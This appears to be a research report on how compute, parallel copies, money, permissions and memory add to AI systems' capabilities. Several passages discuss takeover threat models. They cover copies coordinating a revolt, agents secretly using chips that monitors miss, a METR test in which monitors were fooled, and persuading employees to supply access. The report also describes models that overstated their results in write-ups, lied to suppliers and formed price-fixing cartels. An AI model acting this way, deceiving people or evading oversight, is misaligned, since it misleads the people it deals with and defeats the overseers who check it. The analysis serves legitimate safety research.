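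*When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of these problems. The study gave four agents up to 100 million tokens each on fourteen problems that a program can score, such as speeding up a piece of code. All four agents kept improving up to the limit. Compared with starting again, continuing at first gained several agents more, but by the largest budgets it gained all four less. On a programming contest problem, the ten best human contestants kept improving for days and overtook both agents in the comparison. Liu and colleagues conclude that people accumulate knowledge of a problem as they work on it, in a way that current agents do not.

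The worked example in the previous section used an elasticity of 0.5. If computing power increased in proportion to the depth of embedding, the measurements here would imply an elasticity of about 0.2 for steps completed on the company network, 0.3 for GPT-5 on software tasks, 0.65 for the hacking time horizon and close to zero for HealthBench. These numbers measure different things, so averaging them would be meaningless. But 0.5 is towards the upper end and is probably too high for most work.

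### Factoring large numbers on idle machines

An agent can also use computing power to run other programs, which may matter more than its own reasoning. Two record calculations in September 2026 illustrate this. RSA encryption, which protects much internet traffic, relies on the difficulty of factoring. Recovering two large prime numbers from their product can take an enormous amount of computation, even though multiplying them is easy. Researchers measure this difficulty by factoring numbers from a published list of such products.

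Early that month Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored RSA-260. *New RSA number factored* describes it as an 862-bit number and the largest on the list that anyone had factored. It is unclear whether AI helped. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke* says Lu seemingly did not use any, but mentions conflicting reports from Devin, Cognition's AI agent.

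The second record is a clearer case. In *RSA-896*, Weis (2026) announced that he had factored an 896-bit number with Anthropic's Claude on September 19. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, says that Weis is an Anthropic researcher and that the job ran on idle GPUs, the chips that run most AI models. Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on them, and Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, reports that the calculation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. The job used up to 2,048 GPUs at low priority, between their regular jobs, according to technews (2026) in *Claudeが2048台のGPUで因数分解したRSA-896の話*.

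Using thirty GPU-years in ten days takes about 1,100 GPUs on average. With a single GPU, the same software and the same Claude model would have needed thirty years. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) notes that Claude coordinated computing capacity and did not discover a new algorithm. Skilled programmers with the same machines could presumably have factored the number too, although they might have taken longer to adapt the software. Claude had the machines because a person with access to them wanted it done.

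Even a large fleet of GPUs would not get much further with this method. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks attacks on RSA, estimates that a 2,048-bit number, the size of a standard key today, is about 35 billion times as hard to factor. At that rate, a million GPUs would need about a million years, so only a better algorithm or a different kind of computer would help.

### A research problem that more hardware did not solve

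In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, the research group Epoch AI tested models on a task with no established method to follow (Owen and Bye, 2026). It gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each, worth thousands of dollars, to invent a new way of improving a trained language model. The group then compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent technique by human researchers in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper describing this technique, and neither had internet access during the test.

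On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain. But its method made training much slower, and adjusting for that reduced the figure to 15%. Even this small improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. When they were stuck, both models repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups made the results look better than they were.

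Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the paper in training but still did not match its result. The difficulty was therefore in carrying out the idea as well as in coming up with it.

This test covered one research problem and one amount of GPU time, about a ninetieth of what RSA-896 took, so more GPU time might have produced a better result. But both models were already using GPU time to repeat the same experiment, which suggests that they had run out of good ideas while they still had GPU time left.

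### Which tasks benefit

The two cases differ most in how much work it takes to check an answer. Anyone can confirm a factor with one division. To find out whether a training method is better, a researcher has to train a model with it, perhaps several times, because chance affects the score. AISI similarly found the strongest gains where an agent can check its work and recover from mistakes, as in code, hacking and mathematics. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* presents early evidence from two case studies designed to test agents beyond the narrow, easily verified tasks on which they already make progress.

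Easy checking helps only if the model keeps producing new answers to check. The agents that Liu and colleagues tested could get a score for every attempt, but they still slowed down. On three of the five benchmarks in the study by McFadyen and colleagues, at least 92% of the unsuccessful attempts without feedback ended because the model kept giving much the same answer, even though it had tokens left.

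In an AI takeover, extra computing power would help more with breaking into computers than with persuading people. An agent that tries a stolen password learns immediately whether it works, and can often try again if it doesn't. It would have few chances to persuade a general to disobey orders, and might not learn for weeks whether it had succeeded. It could rehearse the conversation thousands of times with a copy of itself playing the general, but this would help only to the extent that the copy responded as the real general would.

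## How much do many parallel copies add?

A data centre that can run one copy of a model for longer can also run many copies at the same time. In the best-known estimate, published on his blog Cold Takes in 2022, Karnofsky put the number of copies at hundreds of millions.

### Counting the copies

Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Karnofsky took his figures from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report on how much computing power human-level AI might need. He assumed that a system able to do anything a person can do from a computer arrives around 2036, that training it takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing power that trained the system could then run one copy for

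10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds.

A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so 10¹⁶ seconds of work is roughly 300 million years for one copy, or one year for 300 million copies. Karnofsky puts the world's working-age population at about 5 billion, so the copies would equal about 6% of it.

The result depends on the ratio between the computation assumed for training the model and for running a copy. Cotra's central estimate for running a copy is ten times the figure Karnofsky used, which would cut the number of copies from 300 million to 30 million if nothing else changed. The number that can run at once also depends on how fast the hardware is. The figure of 300 million assumes machines that take a year to perform the 10³⁰ operations used in training. If they took three months, they could run more than a billion copies at once.

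The number of copies depends on when the system arrives, because the stock of hardware grows. In Cotra's framework, a system that needs more training compute arrives later, when developers can afford more compute and so have more hardware to run copies on. Karnofsky notes that her central assumptions taken together would give more copies than his estimate, even though each copy would take more compute to run. An early arrival would mean fewer copies. If 10²⁷ operations were enough to train a human-level system and each copy still needed 10¹⁴ operations a second, the same calculation would give only 300,000 copies running for a year.

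In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects such a system much sooner, possibly within one or two years, and gives a smaller number of copies. He writes that the resources used to train the system could run millions of instances, which matches the cluster sizes projected for about 2027. But his instances work at 10 to 100 times human speed, whereas each of Karnofsky's copies does roughly one person's work. Three million instances at 100 times human speed would do as much thinking in a year as Karnofsky's 300 million copies, and a tenth as much at 10 times. Amodei adds that the physical world, or the software an instance uses, may respond too slowly for the instance to benefit from its full speed.

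Both estimates assume that the hardware's owner uses all of it to run copies. AI companies also need chips for experiments and for training the next model, so the actual number of copies would be lower.

### Do copies arrive with capability?

Yudkowsky and Soares expect many copies of a very capable AI to be running almost as soon as it exists, because a company can copy a model at once, while a human expert takes decades to raise and train. They point out that only the most expensive computers could once do speech recognition or real-time 3D graphics, and that this lasted just a few years. The delay is even shorter for a new AI model, because the company starts as many instances as its customers need when it releases the model. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, nobody will observe a very capable system that exists only as a handful of copies.

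Karnofsky calculates that a company that has just trained a model already has the hardware to run a great many copies. The argument is weaker for abilities that appear only when each copy uses a lot of computing power. Suppose a data centre can run a million copies with modest computing power for each. If a new ability requires a hundred times as much computing power per task, only 10,000 copies with that ability can run at once. A developer can also choose to run fewer copies, for example by limiting a new model to a few users or to its own staff.

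### A hundred attempts at one problem

The simplest use of many copies is to have each of them attempt the same problem. If one attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, then n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a model has a 2% chance of succeeding at a task, the chance that at least one of 100 independent copies succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

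Repeated attempts add less than they would if each had the same chance of success on every problem. In *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), a model attempted a set of real software problems up to 250 times each. The share of problems solved at least once rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. If every attempt had had a 15.9% chance on every problem, five attempts would have been enough to pass 56%. The share solved grew about 3.5-fold for 250 times as many attempts, an elasticity of roughly 0.2, which is close to the figure for longer runs by a single agent on AISI's simulated company network.

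Repeated attempts solve fewer problems than the average success rate would suggest, mostly because problems differ in difficulty. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) examined attempts by Llama-3-8B, an old and small model, on 128 competition mathematics problems. The model solved an average problem 27% of the time, so ten independent attempts should have solved 96% of the problems if all were equally hard. They solved 61%, which is what three attempts would achieve under the same assumptions. The model almost never solved 44 of the problems. Adding a different model had limited benefit because it tended to get stuck on the same ones.

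Shah, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UpSkill*, give a rough formula for how much correlated attempts are worth. If ρ is the correlation between the success of any two attempts, then n attempts count as about

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, a hundred attempts count as about nine, and the 0.87 in the example falls to 0.17. Even a million attempts would count as fewer than ten. Shah and colleagues call the formula crude, and at very large n it is probably too pessimistic, since Brown and colleagues found that the share of solved problems kept growing as the number of attempts increased by four orders of magnitude. For a single problem, what matters most is whether the chance per attempt is really 0.02 or practically zero, which a few dozen failures cannot reveal.

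Someone must also recognise the right answer when it appears. With enough attempts, Llama-3-8B produced at least one right answer on 98% of the problems, but its most common answer was right on only about 43%. As *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) points out, a correct answer that appears only once cannot win a vote, and voting cannot correct an error that most copies share. In the example with p = 0.02, about two of the hundred answers would be right, and they would lose to any wrong answer that three copies gave.

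A checker does better than a vote, but an imperfect one sets a ceiling. Suppose it accepts a fraction τ of right answers and a fraction f of wrong ones, and the system submits an accepted answer at random. Iyengar shows that as the number of attempts grows, the probability of submitting a right answer approaches

τp ÷ (τp + f(1 − p)).

If the checker accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, then with p = 0.02 the ceiling is 0.018 ÷ 0.067 ≈ 0.27. A hundred copies already reach it, so a million would do no better. Adding checkers may not help either, because on another set of mathematics problems a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight AI judges. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) found that an automatic checker's mistakes cluster in a similar way. When the checker graded eight attempts by one small model at the same problem, its errors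 carried only as much information as 1.7 independent cases.

If f is zero, as when an agent tries stolen passwords, there is no ceiling. If a plan can be tried only once, as with a coup, an AI system would have to pick the best of its copies' proposals without knowing which would work.

### Dividing the work

Copies can also take different parts of one task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams of up to four on six sets of tasks. It used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, none newer than late 2025. In some teams a coordinator assigned the work. In others the agents discussed it as equals, or worked separately and had their results pasted together. A single agent got as many steps as a whole team combined, to isolate the effect of teamwork.

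| Task | Single agent's score | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 0.349 | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 0.318 | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 0.629 | +6% | −11% |
| Typed computer commands | 0.344 | +2% | −19% |
| Software repair | 0.522 | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 0.568 | −39% | −70% |

The percentages are changes relative to the single agent's score. Averaged over all tasks and team types, the change was −0.3%.

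Kim and colleagues attribute the extremes to how well the work divides. In the financial tasks, one agent could read regulatory news while another searched company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depended on the one before. To build a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone and crafted the wall. A team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, although only the crafting was necessary. It then used up its budget on messages.

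Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent when the single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This threshold is approximate, since the statistical model behind it explained only 37% of the variation in results not used to fit it. But if the pattern holds, better models gain less from dividing a fixed budget among several agents.

Other comparisons at equal budgets had similar results. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found that a single agent matched or beat teams on questions that require combining several facts. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) re-examined nine published studies, in which many of the comparisons were between a team and one quick answer from a single model. Teams had won 123 of the comparisons that could be checked, but 53 of those wins disappeared once the single model also got several attempts. In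 one of the studies, a single run was right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five copies 71.5%, and a vote among five copies working separately 74.7%.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also proves that if all copies start with the same evidence, their messages cannot add information about the answer. Discussion can then help only by adding computation. This fits the finance result, where the agents read different documents.

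These studies test whether it is better to divide a fixed amount of computing power among several agents. Deployment supplies more computing power as well as more copies, so an average effect near zero does not mean that a thousand extra copies are useless. It means that, on average, a small team was worth about as much as the computing power it used. The studies also measure scores, and a team may finish sooner even where it scores no higher. If a fraction s of a project has to be done in sequence and n copies share the rest perfectly, the project goes faster by a factor of

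1 ÷ (s + (1 − s)/n).

With s = 0.1, ten copies work about five times as fast as one, and no number of copies can work more than ten times as fast.

Coordinating many agents adds to the cost of running them. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) reports a test in which between 1 and 32 agents built web applications. Tokens used per agent were lowest at around eight agents, and beyond that total token use grew faster than the number of agents. The number of pairs that might need to coordinate rises from 28 with eight agents to 496 with 32. The test measured cost, not the quality of the applications, and results from a few dozen agents are a poor guide to how millions would perform. Large human organisations avoid most of this coordination problem by having people report to a manager instead of to everyone, and AI systems could do the same.

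### Many ordinary actions at once

Copies can also do the same ordinary task in many places, where every success counts, rather than just one as in the hundred-attempts case. If each of n actions succeeds with probability p, the expected number of successes is np, which doubles when the number of copies doubles. Suppose one organisation in a thousand has left a password exposed. An attacker who can examine 100 organisations a month will find such a password about once every ten months. With a thousand times as many copies and no more hacking skill, the attacker will find about 100 a month.

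*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns about attackers using software that lets AI agents carry out break-ins. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had observed the rise since September 2026. The NCSC said the agents work faster than human attackers without such tools, search exhaustively, learn instantly from failures and cost little to run at scale. They exploited no new weaknesses, and their tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. But a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years could now be found in minutes. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC likewise expects AI to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks but probably not to change attackers' goals.

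This is good evidence that large numbers of attackers can cause harm without any new skill, but it concerns many separate criminals and state groups, each running their own software. Cheap open models and illegally resold access also contributed to the rise. The NCSC thinks standard security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it has seen, so the gain from adding more attackers depends on how many easy targets remain.

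The attacks were also noisy, which makes them easy to detect. That matters most to an attacker who needs one particular target. Suppose each attempt on it succeeds with probability 0.02, and each failure has a 5% chance of causing the defenders to shut the attacker out for good. The chance of ever getting in is then

0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.29,

however many copies the attacker has. Someone who is content with any thousand targets out of a million can afford to lose the ones that notice.

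Similarity between copies also matters less here. Shared errors do not change the expected number of successes, but they make the actual number vary more, because a single security update might stop every copy at once.

### Are the copies a team?

All of these uses require the copies to work towards the same end. Most copies of a deployed model serve unrelated customers in separate sessions, and one copy usually cannot see what another is doing. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that today's AI fleets are not all working in harmony, but note that companies run groups of agents together when they want the best performance at any price. Amodei writes that the copies could work separately or collaborate as humans would. Karnofsky assumes coordination in his argument and says little about how it would happen, beyond suggesting that the AIs could open email accounts and write to each other.

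Copies may not need to communicate to act together. They have identical weights, so if one copy would turn against its users in a certain situation, the others probably would too. The evidence for this is indirect. Shah and colleagues note that repeated attempts by the same model are often very similar, and that training a model to succeed on its first attempt can make them more so. But those attempts all respond to the same prompt. Deployed copies receive different prompts, so they would need a common signal, such as a widely reported war, to act at the same time.

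Suppose 100,000 copies are running and each has a 2% chance of joining a revolt. If they choose independently, about 2,000 will join, scattered among 98,000 that carry on working and might report them. If they always choose alike, there is a 98% chance that none joins and a 2% chance that all do. The expected number is 2,000 in both cases, but the mass defection described in takeover scenarios is a realistic possibility only if the copies choose alike.

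Similarity has disadvantages for the AI systems as well. The more alike the copies are, the less their repeated attempts at a problem add. Similarity also helps the developer, who can test one copy in thousands of simulated crises and learn how all of them would behave, provided the simulations are realistic enough.

Some kinds of cooperation require copies to communicate as well as act alike. A copy that runs a port and a copy that runs a bank could each disrupt the system it runs without exchanging messages. To build a weapon together, they would have to agree on who does what and pass results to each other, which requires a shared channel. A copy that answers one customer's questions in a closed session has no such channel.

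## What do money, accounts and permissions add?

A copy in a closed session also has no money and no account to spend it from. Some deployed agents have both, and they can use money to buy most of the other resources that a deployment supplies.

The most direct use of money is to buy computing power. With $60,000, an agent could pay for about 6,000 of AISI's $10 hacking runs, though spending more on a single run brings diminishing returns.

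Money also buys data, software and equipment. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an experiment with an AI-run office shop, the agent received customer-tracking software and a stock list that always showed what each item had cost. The shop's popular tungsten cubes became easier to sell at a profit after the experimenters bought a laser etching machine and could add logos themselves.

Hiring a person, unlike buying more compute, can give a model an ability it lacks entirely. A model without a robot cannot lift a box, however many tokens it uses. The first hour of a worker's time may therefore add more to what the model can do than another thousand hours on a GPU.

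### From a plan to an effect

More computing power tends to improve results gradually, but an account works more like a switch. Suppose an agent that runs a café has worked out exactly how much bread to order. It still needs an account with a wholesaler, a way to pay and somebody to take the delivery. If any of these is missing, no bread arrives. Once the first account works, an account with a second wholesaler adds little.

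Permissions also change the effect the same text can have. A press release drafted by a chatbot is only text, but if an agent publishes it through a company's official account, the share price may move. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* lists sending such official communications, making payments and managing computer systems among the things an agent may be able to do. In a July 2026 test by AISI, live internet access let a model's actions reach real people.

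Authority over people is a less dependable way for an AI system to get things done than a login, because people can ignore its requests. An AI agent called Luna manages a San Francisco shop, where a clerk sometimes ignores its requests to check something in the back because he does not want to leave the sales floor unattended. "It's almost like I'm running the store," he said in an interview quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

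### Shops run by AI agents

Andon Labs, the start-up behind that shop, has put AI agents in charge of several small businesses. An early one was a small fridge and some baskets in Anthropic's office, which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran for about a month in 2025. According to Anthropic, the business lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, the agent only said it would keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and it announced that it would stop offering discount codes but offered them again within days.

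By August 2025, seven such machines had made over $14,000 in total sales, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Anthropic's second phase used newer models and better tools, and added machines in New York and London. Weekly losses largely disappeared. One of the most useful changes was a procedure requiring the agent to check prices and delivery times before answering a customer. Employees had also begun to tire of haggling, which helped. People still stocked the shelves and stepped in when the agents made bad decisions. In one case, the agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

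AI agents running a kiosk in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom started with $1,000 and ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, according to Futurism. Reporters also persuaded the system to give away its entire stock, and it went bankrupt.

Budgets grew in 2026, when an agent built on Google's Gemini received $21,000 to run a café in Stockholm. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that the agent arranged electricity, internet, permits for outdoor seating and job advertisements. It then ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, as well as canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used, and on some days it ordered bread too late. An Andon Labs employee suggested that the agent lost track of old orders once they no longer fitted into the text it could read at once.

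In about four weeks the café took $5,700 in sales and used up more than $16,000 of its budget. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* mentions a $13,000 deposit among the agent's first tasks. If the deposit came out of the same budget, it made up most of the spending.

Luna, an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had $100,000, a company card and instructions to open a shop and make a profit. It chose the stock, set the prices, commissioned a muralist and hired staff. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes how Luna handled a worker who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its records for the policy and reconsider. After five months, $60,000 was left, and the shop's revenue was far below the cost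 of running the model.

### A simulated year in business

Andon Labs also tests models in a simulation in which each starts with $500 and manages a vending machine for a year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes complications such as dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 took first place with an average final balance of $11,182 over five runs, according to TechFeed. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about $8,000 some months earlier.

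Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000 in the simulation, more than five times Opus 5's result. Its co-founder Lukas Petersson seems more impressed by how AI runs the real machine in Anthropic's office, telling Fortune (2026), "I don't actually think humans can do much better." Petersson has a commercial interest in that view, but an office fridge may also leave less room for skill than the simulation does.

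Some of the simulated profit came from dishonesty. In a version of the test where models compete, Opus 5 invented rival quotes to bargain with suppliers and broke 11 truces with other agents, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds over six runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won, with about $7,400 to Opus 5's $7,000 in one round, so success did not require cheating customers.

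Other results suggest that honest agents earn less. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and earned less. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that its successor in the tests, Claude Fable 5, lied to a supplier and formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other simulations. Real suppliers might refuse to deal again with an agent they caught lying, which would hurt a business meant to last decades more than one that closes after a year.

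### Did more money help?

| Business | Model | Starting funds | Result | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated vending machine | Claude Opus 5 | $500 | $11,182 on average after a simulated year | Ignored refund requests |
| Newsroom kiosk | Claude | $1,000 | Bankrupt | Gave its stock away |
| Stockholm café | Gemini | $21,000 | Under $5,000 left after about four weeks | Lost track of past orders |
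| San Francisco shop | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $100,000 | $60,000 left after five months | Stocked things few people wanted |

None of these trials gave the same model two different budgets, so they cannot isolate the effect of money. Opus 5 is also newer and stronger than the model Luna runs on, and might have run the shop better.

Larger budgets clearly let the agents operate for longer. Luna's shop lost about $8,000 a month, and at that rate the kiosk's $1,000 would have lasted four days. Larger budgets also allowed actions that a small budget rules out, such as fitting out a shop. There is little sign that they improved the agents' judgement. The changes that helped in Anthropic's office were newer models, better records and a compulsory check before each quote, none of which required a larger budget.

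An agent that loses 10% of its funds each month loses $100 on a budget of $1,000 and $10,000 on a budget of $100,000. A profitable agent can grow only while it can find profitable uses for its money. A single vending machine has a limited number of customers, so giving Opus 5 $50,000 at the start would not have multiplied its earnings by a hundred. A system able to run many businesses would have more room to grow, but it would first need to be able to run one well.

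### Owned, used and freely directed resources

A company's wealth is a poor guide to how much its AI system can spend. Suppose, as before, that a company owns 100,000 chips. It trains models and runs experiments on 60,000, and uses the other 40,000 to run its current model, mostly for customers. A copy of the model could use a few of its tokens for some purpose of its own, but it would lose the results when a closed session ended.

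The company also lets some copies work as agents that start their own programs on 200 of the chips. Employees decide what the programs are for, and monitoring software checks for any other use. If the software can't detect misuse of up to 1% of those chips, the agents can secretly use two chips for their own purposes.

| | Chips | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Owned by the company | 100,000 | 100% |
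| Used to run the model | 40,000 | 40% |
| Open to programs the model starts | 200 | 0.2% |
| Freely directed without detection | 2 | 0.002% |

These numbers are invented, but they show how owned and freely directed resources can differ by more than four orders of magnitude. The error carries over to capability. With an elasticity of 0.2, roughly the figure for AISI's simulated company network, someone who assumed that the model could direct all 100,000 chips would overestimate its effective capability by a factor of

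50,000^0.2 ≈ 9,

and with an elasticity of 0.5 by a factor of about 220.

The agents could also seize all 200 chips openly. If the company took ten minutes to shut the agents down, they would gain about 33 chip-hours, whereas secretly using two chips for a month would give them 1,440. Seizing the chips openly would yield more only if the shutdown took longer than about seven hours. How much compute a system can freely direct therefore depends on how quickly people react as well as on what they notice.

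The best evidence on real companies is METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which examines how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use their most capable models internally. It concludes that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

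In part of the study, a METR researcher tested the monitoring by working inside Anthropic for several weeks, acting as a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but monitors that also read the researcher's notes would have caught this almost at once. Current models have to write out their reasoning on hard problems, which gives monitors something similar to read.

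Money can also be divided into what an agent spends for other people and what it spends on itself. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, copies of Claude bought and sold belongings for 69 employees, who each had $100 to spend, according to ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI‑agent marketplace*. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal* reports that the agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in a week. One employee let an agent buy itself a present for under $5, and it offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls, less than a thousandth of the money that changed hands.

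Luna has much more discretion, but it does not own its shop either. Andon Labs legally employs the staff, and its people reviewed the dismissal before carrying it out. Luna told Sherwood News which services it uses for payments, sales and staff records, and said that Andon Labs handles all the computing. Luna can therefore order candles for the shop but may have no way to rent a server for itself.

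A willing human can provide much of the access a system lacks. The Anthropic researcher who factored RSA-896 with Claude let it use up to 2,048 GPUs, far more than the two chips in the example. A system with its own plan might gain more by persuading one well-placed employee than by evading the monitors.

### How permissions widen

Andon Labs' projects show how much an agent's permissions can grow in about eighteen months. In early 2025 the agent in Anthropic's office could search the web and set prices, but its email tool could not send real emails. By the end of that year it had a web browser and could collect payments, though a human still had to approve its purchases. In April 2026 Luna got a company card and the power to choose staff. In September Andon Labs announced Pion, a platform that opened with a waiting list and lets other people hand a business to agents with their own email,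 phone, banking and computing environments.

Permissions grew at each step even though the results were mixed. Andon Labs runs these businesses partly to find out what goes wrong, and an ordinary firm might wait for better results before expanding an agent's permissions. But people also get used to an agent. Anthropic noticed that an AI-run business in its office had come to seem normal and that staff had gradually stopped trying to trick the shopkeeper, which left fewer people looking for the agent's faults.

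Close supervision also takes time. If an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and each request takes a person 30 seconds, the approvals take 100 minutes a day. Ten such agents would need almost 17 hours. Stix and colleagues recommend giving a system only the permissions its task requires, but a firm with hundreds of agents will be tempted to approve whole categories of action in advance or let another AI system approve them.

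Anthropic tried the second option in its office shop, where it appointed another agent as chief executive to impose some discipline on the first. Discounts fell by about 80%. But the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic attributes this to both agents running on the same model and sharing many of the same blind spots.

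## How much does an AI system gain from being used?

A human manager usually knows a shop much better after five months than on the first day, but Luna lost track of an attendance policy it had written itself. An AI system can improve with use in two ways. It can keep notes while its weights stay fixed, which helps it in the workplace the notes describe. Its developer can also collect records from many users and train the next version on them, so that every copy of that version shares the improvement. Notes are a form of access, whereas retraining raises the next model's stand-alone capability.

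### Learning from notes

*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested note-taking by an agent serving simulated bank customers. The agent had to find the relevant rules among about 700 policy documents and carry out each customer's request. It attempted each of 97 tasks four times. In one condition, the agent learned only whether each attempt had succeeded, and wrote itself a short rule for next time. In another, it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure.

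Mistral Large, a model whose weights anyone can download, succeeded in 6.4% of attempts without notes, 10.3% with notes based on verdicts alone, and 17.0% with notes based on corrections. Notes based on corrections raised Claude Sonnet 5's success rate from 24.8% to 39.7%. These averages include the first attempts, before the agent had any notes on the task. Sonnet 5 solved 26 tasks on the first attempt and 48 on the fourth.

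The researchers work for the company whose product stored the notes. The test suited the product because the same tasks kept recurring and the feedback was always correct. The notes also seem to have helped only with the tasks that had produced them. Late in the first round, the agent could read lessons from most of the other tasks, yet its first attempts were hardly better than those of an agent without notes. Tablan and colleagues suggest this is because each task depends on its own rule. Notes might help more in a workplace where one lesson applies to many jobs.

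Each model also benefited from the other's notes. Mistral Large succeeded in 28.9% of attempts with Sonnet 5's notes, compared with 17.0% with its own. A firm that switches models can therefore keep some of what the old one learned.

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, used jobs in which lessons do carry over. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with cryptic table names, where some prices are in cents and others in dollars. Whatever it works out for one question saves effort on the next, until the tables change halfway through. Each system does the job both with its accumulated experience and with a fresh start for every question. The measure of learning is

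gain = (r₁ − r₀) ÷ (r_max − r₀),

where r₁ is the average score with experience, r₀ the average score without it, and r_max the highest possible average. At a gain of 100%, experience would close the whole gap to a perfect score.

The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the full record of its earlier work in view, gained 25.4%. The same model gained 18.2% when it kept a notepad instead, and ACE, a purpose-built memory system, gained 8.6% at the highest cost. Systems often stuck to wrong early conclusions even after feedback contradicted them.

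The *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tested newer models on 120 series of five linked job assignments. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's coding software, passed 47.7% of the assignments. Letting systems revise failed work after feedback raised scores by a median of 5.3 percentage points across 17 systems. The exam did not measure how much of any system's success came from what it remembered.

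An agent that works for months cannot keep its full record in view, so it has to condense it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* that repeated condensing damages the record. They gave agents a long series of abstract puzzles and full control over their own notes. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved.

| Model | Without notes | At the best point | After 400 steps |
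|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

By the end, only Sonnet 5 still did better with its notes than without them. Each rewrite can lose details or turn a narrow lesson into an overly general rule. In another test, GPT-5.4 wrote notes from the correct solutions to 19 puzzles it could already solve. It still solved all 19 when it wrote the notes in one pass, but only 10 of them after ten rounds of revising the notes puzzle by puzzle. Agents that could keep the original records did about twice as well as agents that had to condense them.

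It is unclear whether better models gain more from experience. *LifeMem* (2026) reports larger gains for weaker models, while *ContinualSkillBench* finds that stronger models benefit more reliably. The banking test could support either view. With corrections, Mistral Large's success rate grew 2.6-fold and Sonnet 5's only 1.6-fold, but Sonnet 5 gained more percentage points.

Notes would also help an AI system pursue a plan of its own, if later sessions could read them and continue where earlier ones left off. But people can read the notes too, so keeping them risks exposing the plan if anyone checks.

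### From a keystroke to a new model

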